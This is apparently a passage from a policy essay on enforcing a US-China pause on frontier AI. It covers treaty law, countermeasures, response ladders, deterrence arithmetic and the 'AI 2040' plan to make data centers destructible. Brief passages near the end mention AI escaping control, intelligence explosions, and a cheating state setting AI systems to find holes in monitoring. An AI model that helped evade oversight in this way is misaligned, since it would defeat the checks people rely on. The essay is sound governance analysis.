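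On May 19, 1992, Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. That October, Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted 80% to 90% of its water into a canal to supply the power plant. Czechoslovakia split up at the end of the year, and Slovakia took over its side of the dispute.

The International Court of Justice found both sides in the wrong. Hungary had pleaded necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The judges accepted that the environment was an essential interest. But they held that uncertainty about future harm did not establish a grave and imminent danger, and that Hungary had other remedies, such as purifying the river water. Even a real necessity would have excused Hungary only while it lasted, and would not have ended the treaty.

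The judges also held that Hungary had terminated the treaty too early. Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the river in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. Until then it had only been building, and it could still have abandoned the work if the two sides had reached a deal. Hungary had also given only six days' notice. Because Hungary's own earlier violation had led Czechoslovakia to turn to Variant C, the court held that Hungary would have compromised its right to terminate even if Czechoslovakia had already committed a material breach.

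Slovakia argued that Variant C was at least a lawful countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that the law permits in response to another state's violation. The judges agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty first and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. But they found the response disproportionate to the injury, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of most of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

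Both countries had violated the treaty, but it remained in force. The court told them to negotiate and compensate each other, and years later they still had not carried out the judgment. The judges disagreed about where preparation ends and a violation begins. According to The Slovak Spectator's *The Hague duel vote highlights*, they voted 9 to 6 that Czechoslovakia could build Variant C, but 10 to 5 that it could not put it into operation.

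The ruling on preparation matters for AI. If a treaty banned only training, and American satellites spotted a secret Chinese data center under construction, the United States would have no right to terminate the treaty until training began, when it might have little time left to respond. Negotiators can avoid this by banning the preparations too. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would forbid anyone to keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, whether or not the chips were running.

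The United States would be in a position like Hungary's if it resumed training after a false alarm and China did the same in reply. Having violated the treaty first, it could hardly cite the Chinese training as grounds for ending it. The court also held that only a breach of the treaty itself justifies terminating it. If Chinese hackers stole an American company's models, they might violate other rules, but the United States would have to keep pausing unless the pause treaty forbade such theft.

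### A small breach and a late response

Greece tried to use Article 60 after the fact in the International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011). Greece and its northern neighbor, now called North Macedonia, disagreed over the name "Macedonia". In 1995 Greece promised not to oppose its neighbor's entry into international organizations under a provisional name, but in 2008 it opposed the country's admission to NATO. When its neighbor sued, Greece argued that it had been responding to earlier violations.

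The court put the burden of proof on Greece and found only one violation. In 2004 a regiment of the neighbor's army used a symbol that the agreement prohibited, then stopped that year after Greece complained. The court held that this was not a material breach and saw no sign that Greece's objection four years later was a response to it. It concluded that Greece had broken the agreement.

Greece had also claimed a more general right, close to tit-for-tat, to withhold its own performance without notice or any other formality when the other side fails to perform. The court did not decide whether such a right exists, because Greece had not proved the facts it would need. In a separate opinion described in the court's summary, *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), Judge Bruno Simma argued that Article 60 leaves no room for such a right, although countermeasures remain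 available under their own rules. If he is right, a government that wants to answer each small violation of a pause in kind can't rely on treaty law unless the treaty itself allows it.

### Leaving without proving a breach

Many arms control treaties also let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give notice and usually explain its decision, but it needn't prove that anyone cheated. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defenses against terrorists and smaller hostile states. It later used a similar clause to leave the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of violating it.

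A clause like this would let a government act on a suspicion without breaking the law. But under Article 44 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party can use a withdrawal right only for the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A government that only suspects cheating could therefore leave the treaty entirely but not suspend part of it, because partial suspension under Article 60 requires a proven breach. A pause treaty could avoid this by allowing temporary or partial withdrawal.

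Governments could also use the clause as a pretext for resuming the race, though in the running example they would have little reason to. A side that gave a quarter's notice would get 3 points while both still paused and then 1 point per quarter, for a total of 12, compared with 30 for staying in the treaty. Withdrawal becomes attractive mainly to a government that expects to win the race.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys the exit terms of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None of these treaties sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Most of the terms cover withdrawal by a single state. Notice periods range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to twelve in the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, with six in the START treaty on nuclear arms.

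Finke recommends that an agreement to cap the computing power used in AI training last five years and let parties withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. During the five years, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal in case a country that hasn't signed acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data center. The fastest data center build of this kind so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to resume development by the time the data center was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

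This reasoning doesn't apply to a suspected cheat within the pause, which may have finished building before anyone notices. Four months' notice would then add more than a quarter to its head start. But without the clause, a government that suspected cheating and couldn't prove it would have no lawful way out. Under Article 56, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal generally doesn't permit it, and where the parties intended to allow it, the notice period is at least twelve months. Finke himself warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. A short notice period for suspected cheating, with a right to an immediate inspection, would probably suit a two-power pause better than either four months' notice or no exit.

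### Undeclared chips at one site

Suppose a two-party treaty adopts the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any group of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. An inspector then finds undeclared H100s in a Chinese warehouse.

The number of chips affects how serious this is. If they run at 40% of their theoretical maximum, 2,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks, while 20 chips would need about four years. Here is how a court might classify different findings:

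| What the inspector establishes | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| 2,000 chips, but the deadline for moving them to a monitored facility has not passed | No breach |
| 12 chips | No breach |
| 20 chips in a university laboratory that misunderstood the rule | Minor breach |
| 2,000 chips still in sealed crates after a shipping error, which Beijing moves to a monitored facility within days | Probably a minor breach |
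| 2,000 chips, hidden and connected, with no evidence of training | Probably a material breach |
| Records of a training run above the limit | Material breach |
| Officials who keep the inspector out or erase the records | Probably a material breach |

No court has ruled on anything like this, so the classifications are guesses. How to classify the hidden, connected chips depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty banned only training, hiding and connecting the chips would be preparation and not a breach.

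It also matters who hid the chips. In the Greek case, the International Court of Justice did not hold the neighboring government responsible for offensive billboards that private individuals had put up, and which the government said it had promptly gotten removed. Beijing could make a similar argument if a company had deceived it, unless the treaty made each government responsible for every chip on its territory. Even with such a clause, seizing the chips and opening the company's records would help Beijing show that it still intended to keep the pause.

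The treaty could settle much of this in advance, because Article 60 allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach. For example, it could define 1,000 undeclared chips or a refused inspection as a material breach, and give the violator 30 days to correct smaller violations. Washington and Beijing would then know which response to expect from each other and have less to argue about after a discovery.

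### If the pause is only a pledge

The rules on material breach would apply whether the United States joined a pause through a treaty or an executive agreement. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to bind the United States and an executive agreement doesn't (Congressional Research Service, 2015), but international law treats both as treaties. The two presidents could also announce a pause as a political pledge, which wouldn't be legally binding, so the rules on material breach wouldn't apply.

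Under a pledge, each side could resume development for any reason, without giving notice or proving anything. Responding to a false alarm would be a mistake but would not break the law. Tit-for-tat, partial responses and fixed-length suspensions would all be legal from the start. This flexibility would be valuable if the two sides expected to revise their response rule as they learned how reliable the monitoring was.

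The same freedom would make a pledge easier to abandon. A new president could drop it in a speech, and neither side would then have a duty to avoid obstructing its resumption. Cheating on the pledge would also not be unlawful in itself, so the other side could not lawfully respond with countermeasures that break its other legal obligations.

The practical difference between a treaty and a pledge may be smaller than it seems for two powers that would not submit to a court anyway. Finke assumes that even under a binding agreement, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they could shut down each other's AI. Breaking a treaty would probably damage a government's reputation more than breaking a pledge, especially if the treaty had defined the violation beforehand. But a pledge with a detailed response rule might be more durable than a treaty that left both governments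 to argue about what counts as a material breach.

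## Proportional countermeasures and the steps open to AI powers

Article 60 lets a government respond only to a material breach, so it doesn't cover a small violation of a pause, such as a data center that files its chip records two months late. The law of countermeasures allows a response to such violations. If Beijing held back its records, Washington could hold back its own, which would normally break the treaty. The treaty would stay in force, and Washington would have to start reporting again once Beijing did. According to a note in the casebook extract *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), countermeasures are available after minor breaches as well as material ones, though it is less clear how the two sets of rules interact when a breach is material.

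### What Articles 49 to 54 allow

The International Law Commission set out the rules on countermeasures in 2001, in Articles 49 to 54 of its Articles on State Responsibility, and explains each one in its commentary, *Countermeasures* (2001). The Articles on State Responsibility are not a treaty, but courts and arbitrators rely on many of them as statements of customary law.

Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for a wrongful act, and only to get it to stop the violation and make reparation, not to punish it. It must also choose, as far as possible, a measure that it can later reverse. Withholding data or chips easily meets this requirement, but training a new model does not, because the researchers keep what they learned. The duty is not absolute, since some effects can't be undone, but the Commission warns that irreparable damage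 could amount to punishment.

Article 50 forbids the threat or use of force, so a state can't justify even a threat to bomb a data center as a countermeasure. A state must also respect fundamental human rights, protect the safety of diplomats, and follow any procedure the two sides have for settling the dispute. Washington could not, for example, respond to a Chinese violation by leaving the treaty's complaints panel.

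Under Article 51, the response must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the violation was and which rights are at stake. Courts consider more than the sums of money involved. In the Danube case, the deciding factor was Hungary's right to a fair share of the river.

Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the other to comply, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. Article 52 allows it to take these steps almost simultaneously, and to take urgent measures without notice. The Commission gives the example of a state that could empty its foreign bank accounts before anyone froze them. Chips could disappear just as quickly, so Washington might lawfully stop a shipment before giving notice. If the violation has ended and the case is before a court that can bind both sides, the countermeasures must stop unless the violator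 is stalling the proceedings. Under Article 53, they must end in any case once the violator has stopped and made reparation.

Article 54 leaves open what other countries may do. After the Polish government imposed martial law in 1981, the United States and other Western countries suspended landing rights for Polish and Soviet airlines without following the procedures in their aviation treaties. The Commission reviewed several such cases and found no clearly recognized right to take countermeasures in the general interest. Japan and the Netherlands make much of the world's chipmaking equipment. If they were outside the pause, they could stop selling it to a country that cheated only if none of their own agreements prohibited this.

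A state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of misjudging the facts. If the United States withheld its records after a false alarm, it would be in breach, would owe China reparation, and would have given China grounds for a countermeasure. This could start a chain of reprisals, with each side citing the law. The damage would still be smaller than if the United States had wrongly terminated the agreement, because it could resume reporting the next day.

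Tribunals applied these conditions strictly when Mexico defended a tax on certain soft drinks as a countermeasure against alleged American violations of the North American trade agreement. In 2007 one tribunal held that Mexico had not introduced the tax to make the United States comply, and that it could have pursued that aim without harming foreign investors. A year later another tribunal rejected the same defense, partly because nobody had established in that case that the United States had broken the agreement.

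### The Air Services arbitration

The main test of proportionality came from a dispute over whether an airline could change planes in London. A 1946 agreement and a later exchange of notes allowed American airlines to fly from the West Coast to Paris via London. In 1978 Pan Am wanted to resume this service and move its passengers in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727. France refused permission because the agreement covered only changes of plane on American or French territory.

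Pan Am flew anyway. On the first two days the French police only wrote reports, according to the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978). On May 3 they surrounded the plane at Orly airport and sent it back to London with its passengers still on board.

The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On May 9 it took a small first step and ordered two French airlines to file their flight schedules. On May 31 it ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles via Montreal, starting on July 12, for as long as France kept Pan Am out. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement on July 11, so the second order never took effect. Until the ruling, Pan Am could make 95 flights in each direction, at most six a week.

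That December, the three arbitrators decided by two votes to one that Pan Am could change planes in London, and unanimously that the United States had been entitled to respond as it did. They wrote that proportionality can only be judged approximately. They refused to compare only Pan Am's losses with those of the French airlines, because the United States was also defending a principle that mattered to its aviation agreements with many other countries. They therefore found that the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". Paul Reuter, one of the arbitrators, accepted this reasoning but still had serious doubts about the size of the response. The Commission later described the American response as rather more severe in its economic effect than the French action.

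The ruling would give a government in an AI pause some room to answer 500 hidden chips with a countermeasure worth more than 500 chips, on the ground that secrecy threatens the whole agreement. But the arbitrators also warned that countermeasures can provoke further reactions and make a conflict worse, and wrote that a state using one should be betting on the other side's wisdom, not its weakness.

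The case is less useful as a guide to acting on suspicion, because both governments knew exactly which plane had landed and who had turned it back. They disagreed only about what the agreement meant. The arbitrators wrote that a state may respond to what is a violation "in one State's view", which might suggest that an honest belief is enough. The Commission rejects that reading and points out that France was in fact in breach. If the Commission is right, the American order was lawful only because the arbitrators had sided with Pan Am, by a single vote, on what the agreement meant.

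### Unfriendly acts that need no violation

A government that only suspects cheating takes less legal risk if it uses retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but break no obligation. The International Law Commission's examples include limits on diplomatic contacts, embargoes and an end to voluntary aid. Because these acts are lawful in themselves, they don't require a prior violation, and the rules on proportionality and notice don't apply. Washington could cancel a summit or refuse an export license for AI chips after a single alarm or without one.

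Whether a trade measure counts as retorsion depends on what the two sides have promised each other. In 1982, European countries banned imports from Argentina after it took control of part of the Falkland Islands. The ban broke world trade rules unless a national security exception covered it, and governments disagreed about whether it did. A pause treaty could create the same difficulty. If China agreed to pause in return for a guaranteed supply of American chips, cutting off the chips would break the treaty, and Washington would need a real violation to justify it. Negotiators who want to be able to cut off chips quickly in response to suspicion should leave chip access out of the treaty's promises, or specify when a party may withhold it.

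### A ladder for an AI pause

A government can therefore ask questions and apply lawful pressure while the evidence is weak, but it needs proof before it stops performing the treaty. The ladder below illustrates how the possible steps could be arranged this way and is not a proposal by any government. The initial demand and the lawful trade measures come from the Commission's rules, and the last two steps come from the Vienna Convention. The order, the evidence levels and the release of computing capacity are made up for the example.

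| Step | Evidence needed | Cost if the alarm was false | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | One weak alarm (22% likely to be true) | Very little, though the query hints at what the accuser has seen | Yes |
| Challenge inspection | One ordinary alarm (39%) | The accused reveals some secrets | No, the inspectors keep what they learned |
| Denser monitoring | An ordinary alarm that the inspection left open | More secrets and more expense | It can remove the sensors but not take back the data |
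| Lost trade or chip access | Cheating more likely than not | Both economies lose business, and the accused may retaliate | Mostly, though some customers won't return |
| Matched and capped release of computing capacity | A proven violation | AI progress that nobody needed, and a breach by the accuser | It can lock up the chips again but not erase the knowledge |
| Partial suspension | A proven material breach | Up to 2 points per side per quarter, and a breach by the accuser | It can restore the treaty but not erase the progress |
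| Exit | A proven material breach that earlier steps didn't end | About 20 points per side | Only with a new treaty |

This ladder relies heavily on challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to sites that the accuser picks. The treaty would have to provide for them. Suppose both governments use the low evidence threshold, at which 81% of cheating quarters and 15% of compliant ones raise an alarm, but an alarm leads only to an inspection. Suppose inspectors also confirm 90% of real violations and clear 90% of innocent sites. In any quarter, a cheat then has a 73% chance of a confirmed alarm, and a complying side has a 1.5% chance. With a 5% prior probability of cheating, a confirmed alarm is 72% likely to be true. But each complying side would have to admit inspectors about once every seven quarters, and the 90% confirmation rate may be optimistic if the accused can move its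 chips before the inspectors arrive.

The capped release comes closest to what the Air Services arbitrators approved, since it responds to a violation in the same field. If inspectors proved that China had trained models on 2,000 hidden H100s for a quarter, the United States could take 2,000 H100s out of storage, train on them for a quarter, and lock them up again. The cap would show Beijing that this was not the start of a race. But at 40% of their theoretical maximum, 2,000 H100s can perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in a quarter, six times the training-run limit in the treaty Scher and colleagues proposed. The treaty could instead require the violator to lock up 2,000 of its declared chips for a quarter. That would penalize the violator without adding to anyone's AI progress, but it would work only if the violator cooperated.

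### Trade and chips as leverage

Some American writers want to use economic pressure to get an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China won't accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Applied to trade or chips, the same threat could help sustain the deal afterward, because a government can tighten or loosen such limits in steps. For example, Washington could cut China's chip purchases by a tenth after an unanswered query and by half after a refused inspection, then restore them after a clean inspection.

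AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recommends that the United States set the quality of the chips it exports according to the performance of China's own chips, to keep the American advantage in computing power fixed. The article is about export policy in general, but a rule for responding to suspected cheating could raise or lower the permitted quality.

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks the United States has to apply pressure before any deal. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, he argues that an effective agreement is out of reach as long as China believes it can catch up and doesn't fear reprisal for noncompliance. He estimated that China was eight months behind and that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24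 months. With a wider gap, he argues, China would have more reason to want limits on American AI and would be much more likely to keep its side of a bargain.

McGuire is probably right that China would be more likely to cheat if it expected no reprisal. But he also writes that any agreement would be impossible to verify, and a threat of reprisal does little to deter a government that doesn't expect to get caught. He answers that superior American AI would make Beijing fear detection, which may be true but is hard to rely on without an estimate of the detection rate. Also, if Washington had already cut off all the chips, it would have none left to withhold after a violation, unless it first restored some as a reward for pausing. And if Goldstein and Salib are right about what China will refuse, a deal that froze a two-year American lead would be especially hard to get.

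Trade pressure also hurts the country that applies it. China has reduced its dependence on the American market and shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets (ChinaFile, *Chips and Soybeans*). *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, December 2025) attributed a change in American chip controls to fear of trade disruption. In July 2026, analysts warned that new technology curbs and tariffs could sour the coming Xi-Trump summit (Yang, 2026, *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?*). The summit extended the trade truce by only two months (García Herrero, 2026, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*).

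American policy on chips was still unsettled in early December 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing chip controls, with a middle path more likely than either. Beijing would therefore have reason to doubt both that Washington would cut off chips after a violation and that it would restore them after a false alarm.

### Why a proportionate penalty may not deter

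For a penalty to deter, cheating has to raise the expected loss by at least as much as the cheat gains. At a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, cheating raises the chance of a penalty by 55 percentage points, since a complying side sometimes gets penalized too. This gives a simple condition:

penalty ≥ gain ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The penalty must be at least 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, times the gain from cheating. In the running example the gain is 2 points, so the penalty must be at least about 3.6 points. If the penalty comes a quarter later and counts at 0.9 of its value, it must be at least about 4.0 points.

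Proportionality depends mainly on the victim's injury, not on the violator's gain. When China cheats for a quarter, it gains 2 points, while the United States falls from 3 points to 0. A response that takes 3 points from China is therefore proportionate to the injury, but it is too small to deter cheating. The table shows how the penalty needed for deterrence changes with the detection rate if the false alarm rate stays at 5%.

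| Detection rate | Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Points needed, with a quarter's delay | Compared with the injury of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.7 | 14.8 | 4.9 times |
| 40% | 2.9 | 6.3 | 2.1 times |
| 60% | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 1.3 | 3.0 | About equal |
| 95% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 times |

The Air Services arbitrators accepted a response somewhat harsher than the violation, so a penalty one-third larger than the injury might be lawful, but one of five times the injury almost certainly wouldn't be.

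The ban on punishment may be a bigger obstacle than the limit on size. Countermeasures have to end once the violator has stopped and made reparation, so a violator that gives in as soon as it is caught can limit its loss. Suppose it then repairs the whole injury and loses 3 points. The other side detects cheating only 60% of the time, and the loss comes a quarter late, which discounts it by a factor of 0.9. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 × 3 = 1.62 points, less than the 2 points the violator gained by cheating.

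Better detection is the most direct remedy. At a detection rate of 80%, a penalty equal to the injury is just enough to deter cheating. Combining a low evidence threshold with an inspection gives rates of 73% and 1.5%, which would lower the required penalty to 3.1 points.

The two sides could also agree on larger penalties in advance. The rules on countermeasures apply only where a treaty doesn't replace them, so a pause treaty could set the penalty for a quarter of hidden training at two quarters in which only the other side may develop. The violator would lose 5.7 points, more than the 4.0 needed, and a penalty that both governments had accepted would be hard to call disproportionate. World Trade Organization members already have special rules of this kind, which require authorization before a member suspends trade concessions in retaliation. The treaty would need careful drafting, because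 one that forbids suspending an obligation under any circumstances also excludes countermeasures that would suspend it.

Penalties can also increase for repeat violations. If the first violation carries a 3-point penalty and any later one carries 6, a first quarter of cheating still yields a net gain of about half a point. A second quarter doesn't, because the expected loss is then almost 3 points. A repeated violation is arguably graver, and Article 51 takes gravity into account. But a complying side has a 26% chance of setting off at least two false alarms in five years, so only violations confirmed by inspection should count toward the higher penalty.

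### Cheating one small step at a time

Unlike grim trigger, a ladder is vulnerable to salami tactics, in which a cheater advances through a series of violations, each too small to justify a serious response. Beijing could hide 300 chips, blame a clerical error when Washington asked about them, hand over 100, and hide 300 more somewhere else. Each incident would look minor, but after ten of them Beijing would have 2,000 hidden chips.

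Slow procedures make this worse. Suppose a query, an inspection and new sensors take a quarter each, and the United States keeps pausing in the meantime. A side that cheats throughout gains 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.4 points before any penalty arrives. Even if the penalty were certain, it would have to take 7.4 points from the cheat to deter it, compared with 2.2 if it came after the first quarter.

Since each violation may be small, a treaty could base the response on the total number of hidden chips found over several years. It could reduce delay by making the steps escalate automatically. For example, the accused might have 14 days to answer a query and another 14 to admit inspectors. If it did neither, it would lose half its chip access on day 28 and the rest on day 58, all within one quarter. The accuser's leaders would not have to make a new decision at each step, so the cheat couldn't count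 on them to hesitate. This process could comply with Article 52, since the query can serve as the demand and include notice of the later steps and an offer to negotiate.

But an unanswered query does not prove cheating, because a complying government might refuse an inspection to protect a military laboratory. If a cheat would refuse 90% of the time and a complying side 30%, a refusal triples the odds that a government is cheating. After one ordinary alarm, the chance of cheating would rise from 39% to 65%, which in the example is enough to cut off chip access but well short of proof. The automatic steps should therefore end with the loss of chip access, which a government can restore, and political leaders should decide on anything further by a deadline set in the treaty. A cheat willing to do without imported chips could keep training on the ones it had hidden, so the accuser would need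 some further response that the cheat feared more.

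## Threats to destroy a violator's computing capacity

A violator that doesn't need imported chips may still fear losing the chips it has. The most complete plan based on that fear is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, until 2040. Each side makes its new data centers easy for the other to destroy. *AI 2040* calls this arrangement Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD).

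The deal in the scenario is looser than a complete pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that both sides would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Meanwhile, they would keep building data centers. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the plan's co-authors, gives the reasons. More computing power lets AI do more safety research, and it lets companies use designs that are safer but less efficient. The same chips would speed up a race if the deal collapsed, so the plan needs a way to get rid of them.

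### How each side could disable the other's chips

Kokotajlo described two methods in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026). In the electronic method, the United States and China agree that each country's chips will work only while they keep receiving a code from the other. Either country can then shut down the other's chips by no longer sending the code.

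Under the cruder, physical method, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops would move toward the American sites, and the Americans would destroy their own chips rather than let China have them. The same would happen in reverse in Canada. Nobody would have to fire missiles at a data center outside Washington and risk starting a world war. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, since politicians may suspect that someone can hack the codes.

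*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains why the sites should be so close to the rival. If they were farther away, the two sides might fight over them, the owner might manage to keep them, or neither side might bother to destroy them. After the sites were destroyed, each country would fall back on "cold storage", an agreed reserve of chips in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

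### What would trigger the destruction

*Executive summary* (2026), a reader's digest of the plan, quotes it as saying that the two countries want the computing capacity destroyed "in the case of deal dissolution". The trigger is therefore the end of the deal, and a violation doesn't necessarily end it. If inspectors found 2,000 hidden chips in China, Washington could not tell from the passage whether the deal had dissolved or who was entitled to say so.

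In the interview, Kokotajlo said he could imagine the destruction of computing capacity if one side started a dangerous project and ignored every threat and plea, if the two sides stopped letting each other see what they were doing, or if they went to war over something else, such as Taiwan. It would be a last resort. For less frightening behavior, he expects ordinary diplomacy, with tariffs, extra controls or perhaps exclusion from the Olympics.

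The plan gives an example set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works, which would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The American president and Xi bargain and threaten each other over the phone, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that this deal is incomplete. The plan describes in detail how each country could cripple the other's economy, but it specifies no procedure to follow between a dispute and that destruction. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to produce different results from a contest of strength. It also doubts that the gap is accidental, because Beijing would tend to reject a procedure that Washington would accept, and neither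 would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred its choice. The author argued that openness about research combined with MACD would significantly improve on the present situation even without more structure, and said the team would gladly adopt a better arrangement if someone proposed one.

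The critic is right that governments would want to know the steps in advance, but a response rule is easier to agree on than a procedure for deciding which research is safe, because it only has to specify what follows an unanswered query or a refused inspection. Such graduated steps could come between a dispute and the destruction of computing capacity without giving anyone a deciding vote. They would help much less in the 2031 example, where nobody hides anything and the two governments disagree about the danger.

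### Why a collapse would be worse after years of building

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to flammable buildings that a city puts up while a fire burns outside its gates. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which speed up the research further.

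As Davidson reads the plan, the world's computing capacity grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and 5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040, which Davidson rounds to 600. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

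These figures depend heavily on the factor of five. With a factor of three, the year would shrink to about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also points out that more chips don't shorten every step. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers have to wait a week. A complete explosion within a day therefore seems doubtful, but even one that took several weeks could finish between two of the quarterly reviews in the running example.

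Banned research methods add to the problem posed by chips. Under the plan, companies publish new methods, and governments ban the ones they consider too dangerous. A country that broke the deal could use all the banned methods almost at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to try this would also grow over the years.

Davidson would rather start by banning new data centers and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If that deal broke down, the racers would first have to build the computing capacity they lacked. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative but defended his team's choice on the grounds that governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than more copies or larger versions of current AI. The day after the plan's release, his co-author Larsen noted in *Plan A* that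 limits on computing capacity would also be easier to enforce.

The case for limiting new data centers is stronger under a pause that stops frontier development altogether than in the dispute between Kokotajlo and Davidson. Such a pause doesn't let software improve, so Kokotajlo's main objections to Davidson's alternative are much weaker. The two sides would give up some economic growth and some computing power that safety research could use, but they would depend less on a threat they might not carry out.

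### Whether the injured side would carry out the threat

Forethought points out that fear of retaliation, which makes nuclear deterrence work, would weaken MACD. A nuclear power holds back from attacking because its rival would strike back. Under MACD, destroying data centers is the punishment for cheating, so the same fear would discourage punishment. If the United States cheated, China would hesitate to destroy American data centers because the United States would destroy China's in return.

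A threat is credible if carrying it out would still be in the threatener's interest when the time came. Suppose China discovers that the United States has begun to race. Let 100 stand for everything China would have if things went well, and 0 for a disaster, such as an AI that escapes control or American domination. If China joins the race, a disaster follows with probability q. If it destroys the data centers instead, it loses c points to the damage at home, and a probability r of disaster remains, because the United States may already have copied its best models to a safe place. China should carry out the threat if:

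(100 − c) × (1 − r) > 100 × (1 − q)

| Loss from destruction (c) | Remaining chance of disaster (r) | China destroys the data centers if a race has a chance of disaster above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% |
| 40 | 0% | 40% |
| 40 | 20% | 52% |

The first two rows might describe the early years of the deal, and the last two a later economy that runs on AI. As computing capacity grows, destroying it becomes more expensive, which makes the threat harder to believe. But a race also becomes faster and so probably more dangerous, which makes the threat easier to believe. The formula doesn't determine which effect would be larger, but it does show that the outcome depends on what Chinese leaders believe about the risk. Those beliefs could change with one new leader or one reassuring safety study.

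The loss could extend beyond data centers. Davidson argues that China would also have to destroy American chip factories, and the robots that could rebuild them, or the United States would soon recover. By the late 2030s, these targets would make up most of the physical economy in both countries.

Kokotajlo accepts that carrying out the threat would do huge damage, and he thinks it should, so that countries don't destroy each other's chips over a tariff. He also accepts that a bluff might fail. In his example, a new American president who favors AI announces that companies have found a safe way to superintelligence. Other governments doubt it, but not enough to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. He considers this better than a race today because the world would have had several more years to prepare, and the other governments would have judged the danger too small to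 justify destruction. That argument depends on the governments judging correctly, and Kokotajlo names bad decisions by regulators as his team's greatest concern.

Mutual destruction would also affect the two sides unequally. Davidson says that under the plan, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing capacity in 2040 and China 20%, but the United States would hold 80% of the capacity in cold storage and China 8%. After mutual destruction, China would go from about half of America's capacity to a tenth. An American threat to destroy everything is therefore more credible than a Chinese one, and the United States has the stronger incentive to cheat. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes the reverse scenario, in which China's economy depends less on AI chips and China destroys everyone's chips to get ahead. Either imbalance could give one side a motive to declare the deal over.

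A threat can deter cheating even if punishment isn't certain, as long as it is likely enough. Suppose that for the United States, cheating successfully is worth 60 points, an unbroken pause is worth 30, and losing its data centers is worth 0. The United States then gains by cheating unless the chance of destruction is at least 50%. If China has a 60% chance of detecting the cheating in time, it would have to carry out the threat in at least 83% of the cases it detects, since 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5.

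Cheating might also not be detected in time. The plan would put the activity logs of research data centers online in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous project quickly. Davidson worries that a cheat could set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for holes in the monitoring. The cheat could also secretly disable the chip locks and fly in troops to defend its data centers. If destroying the data centers took days, the cheat might have what it needed by then.

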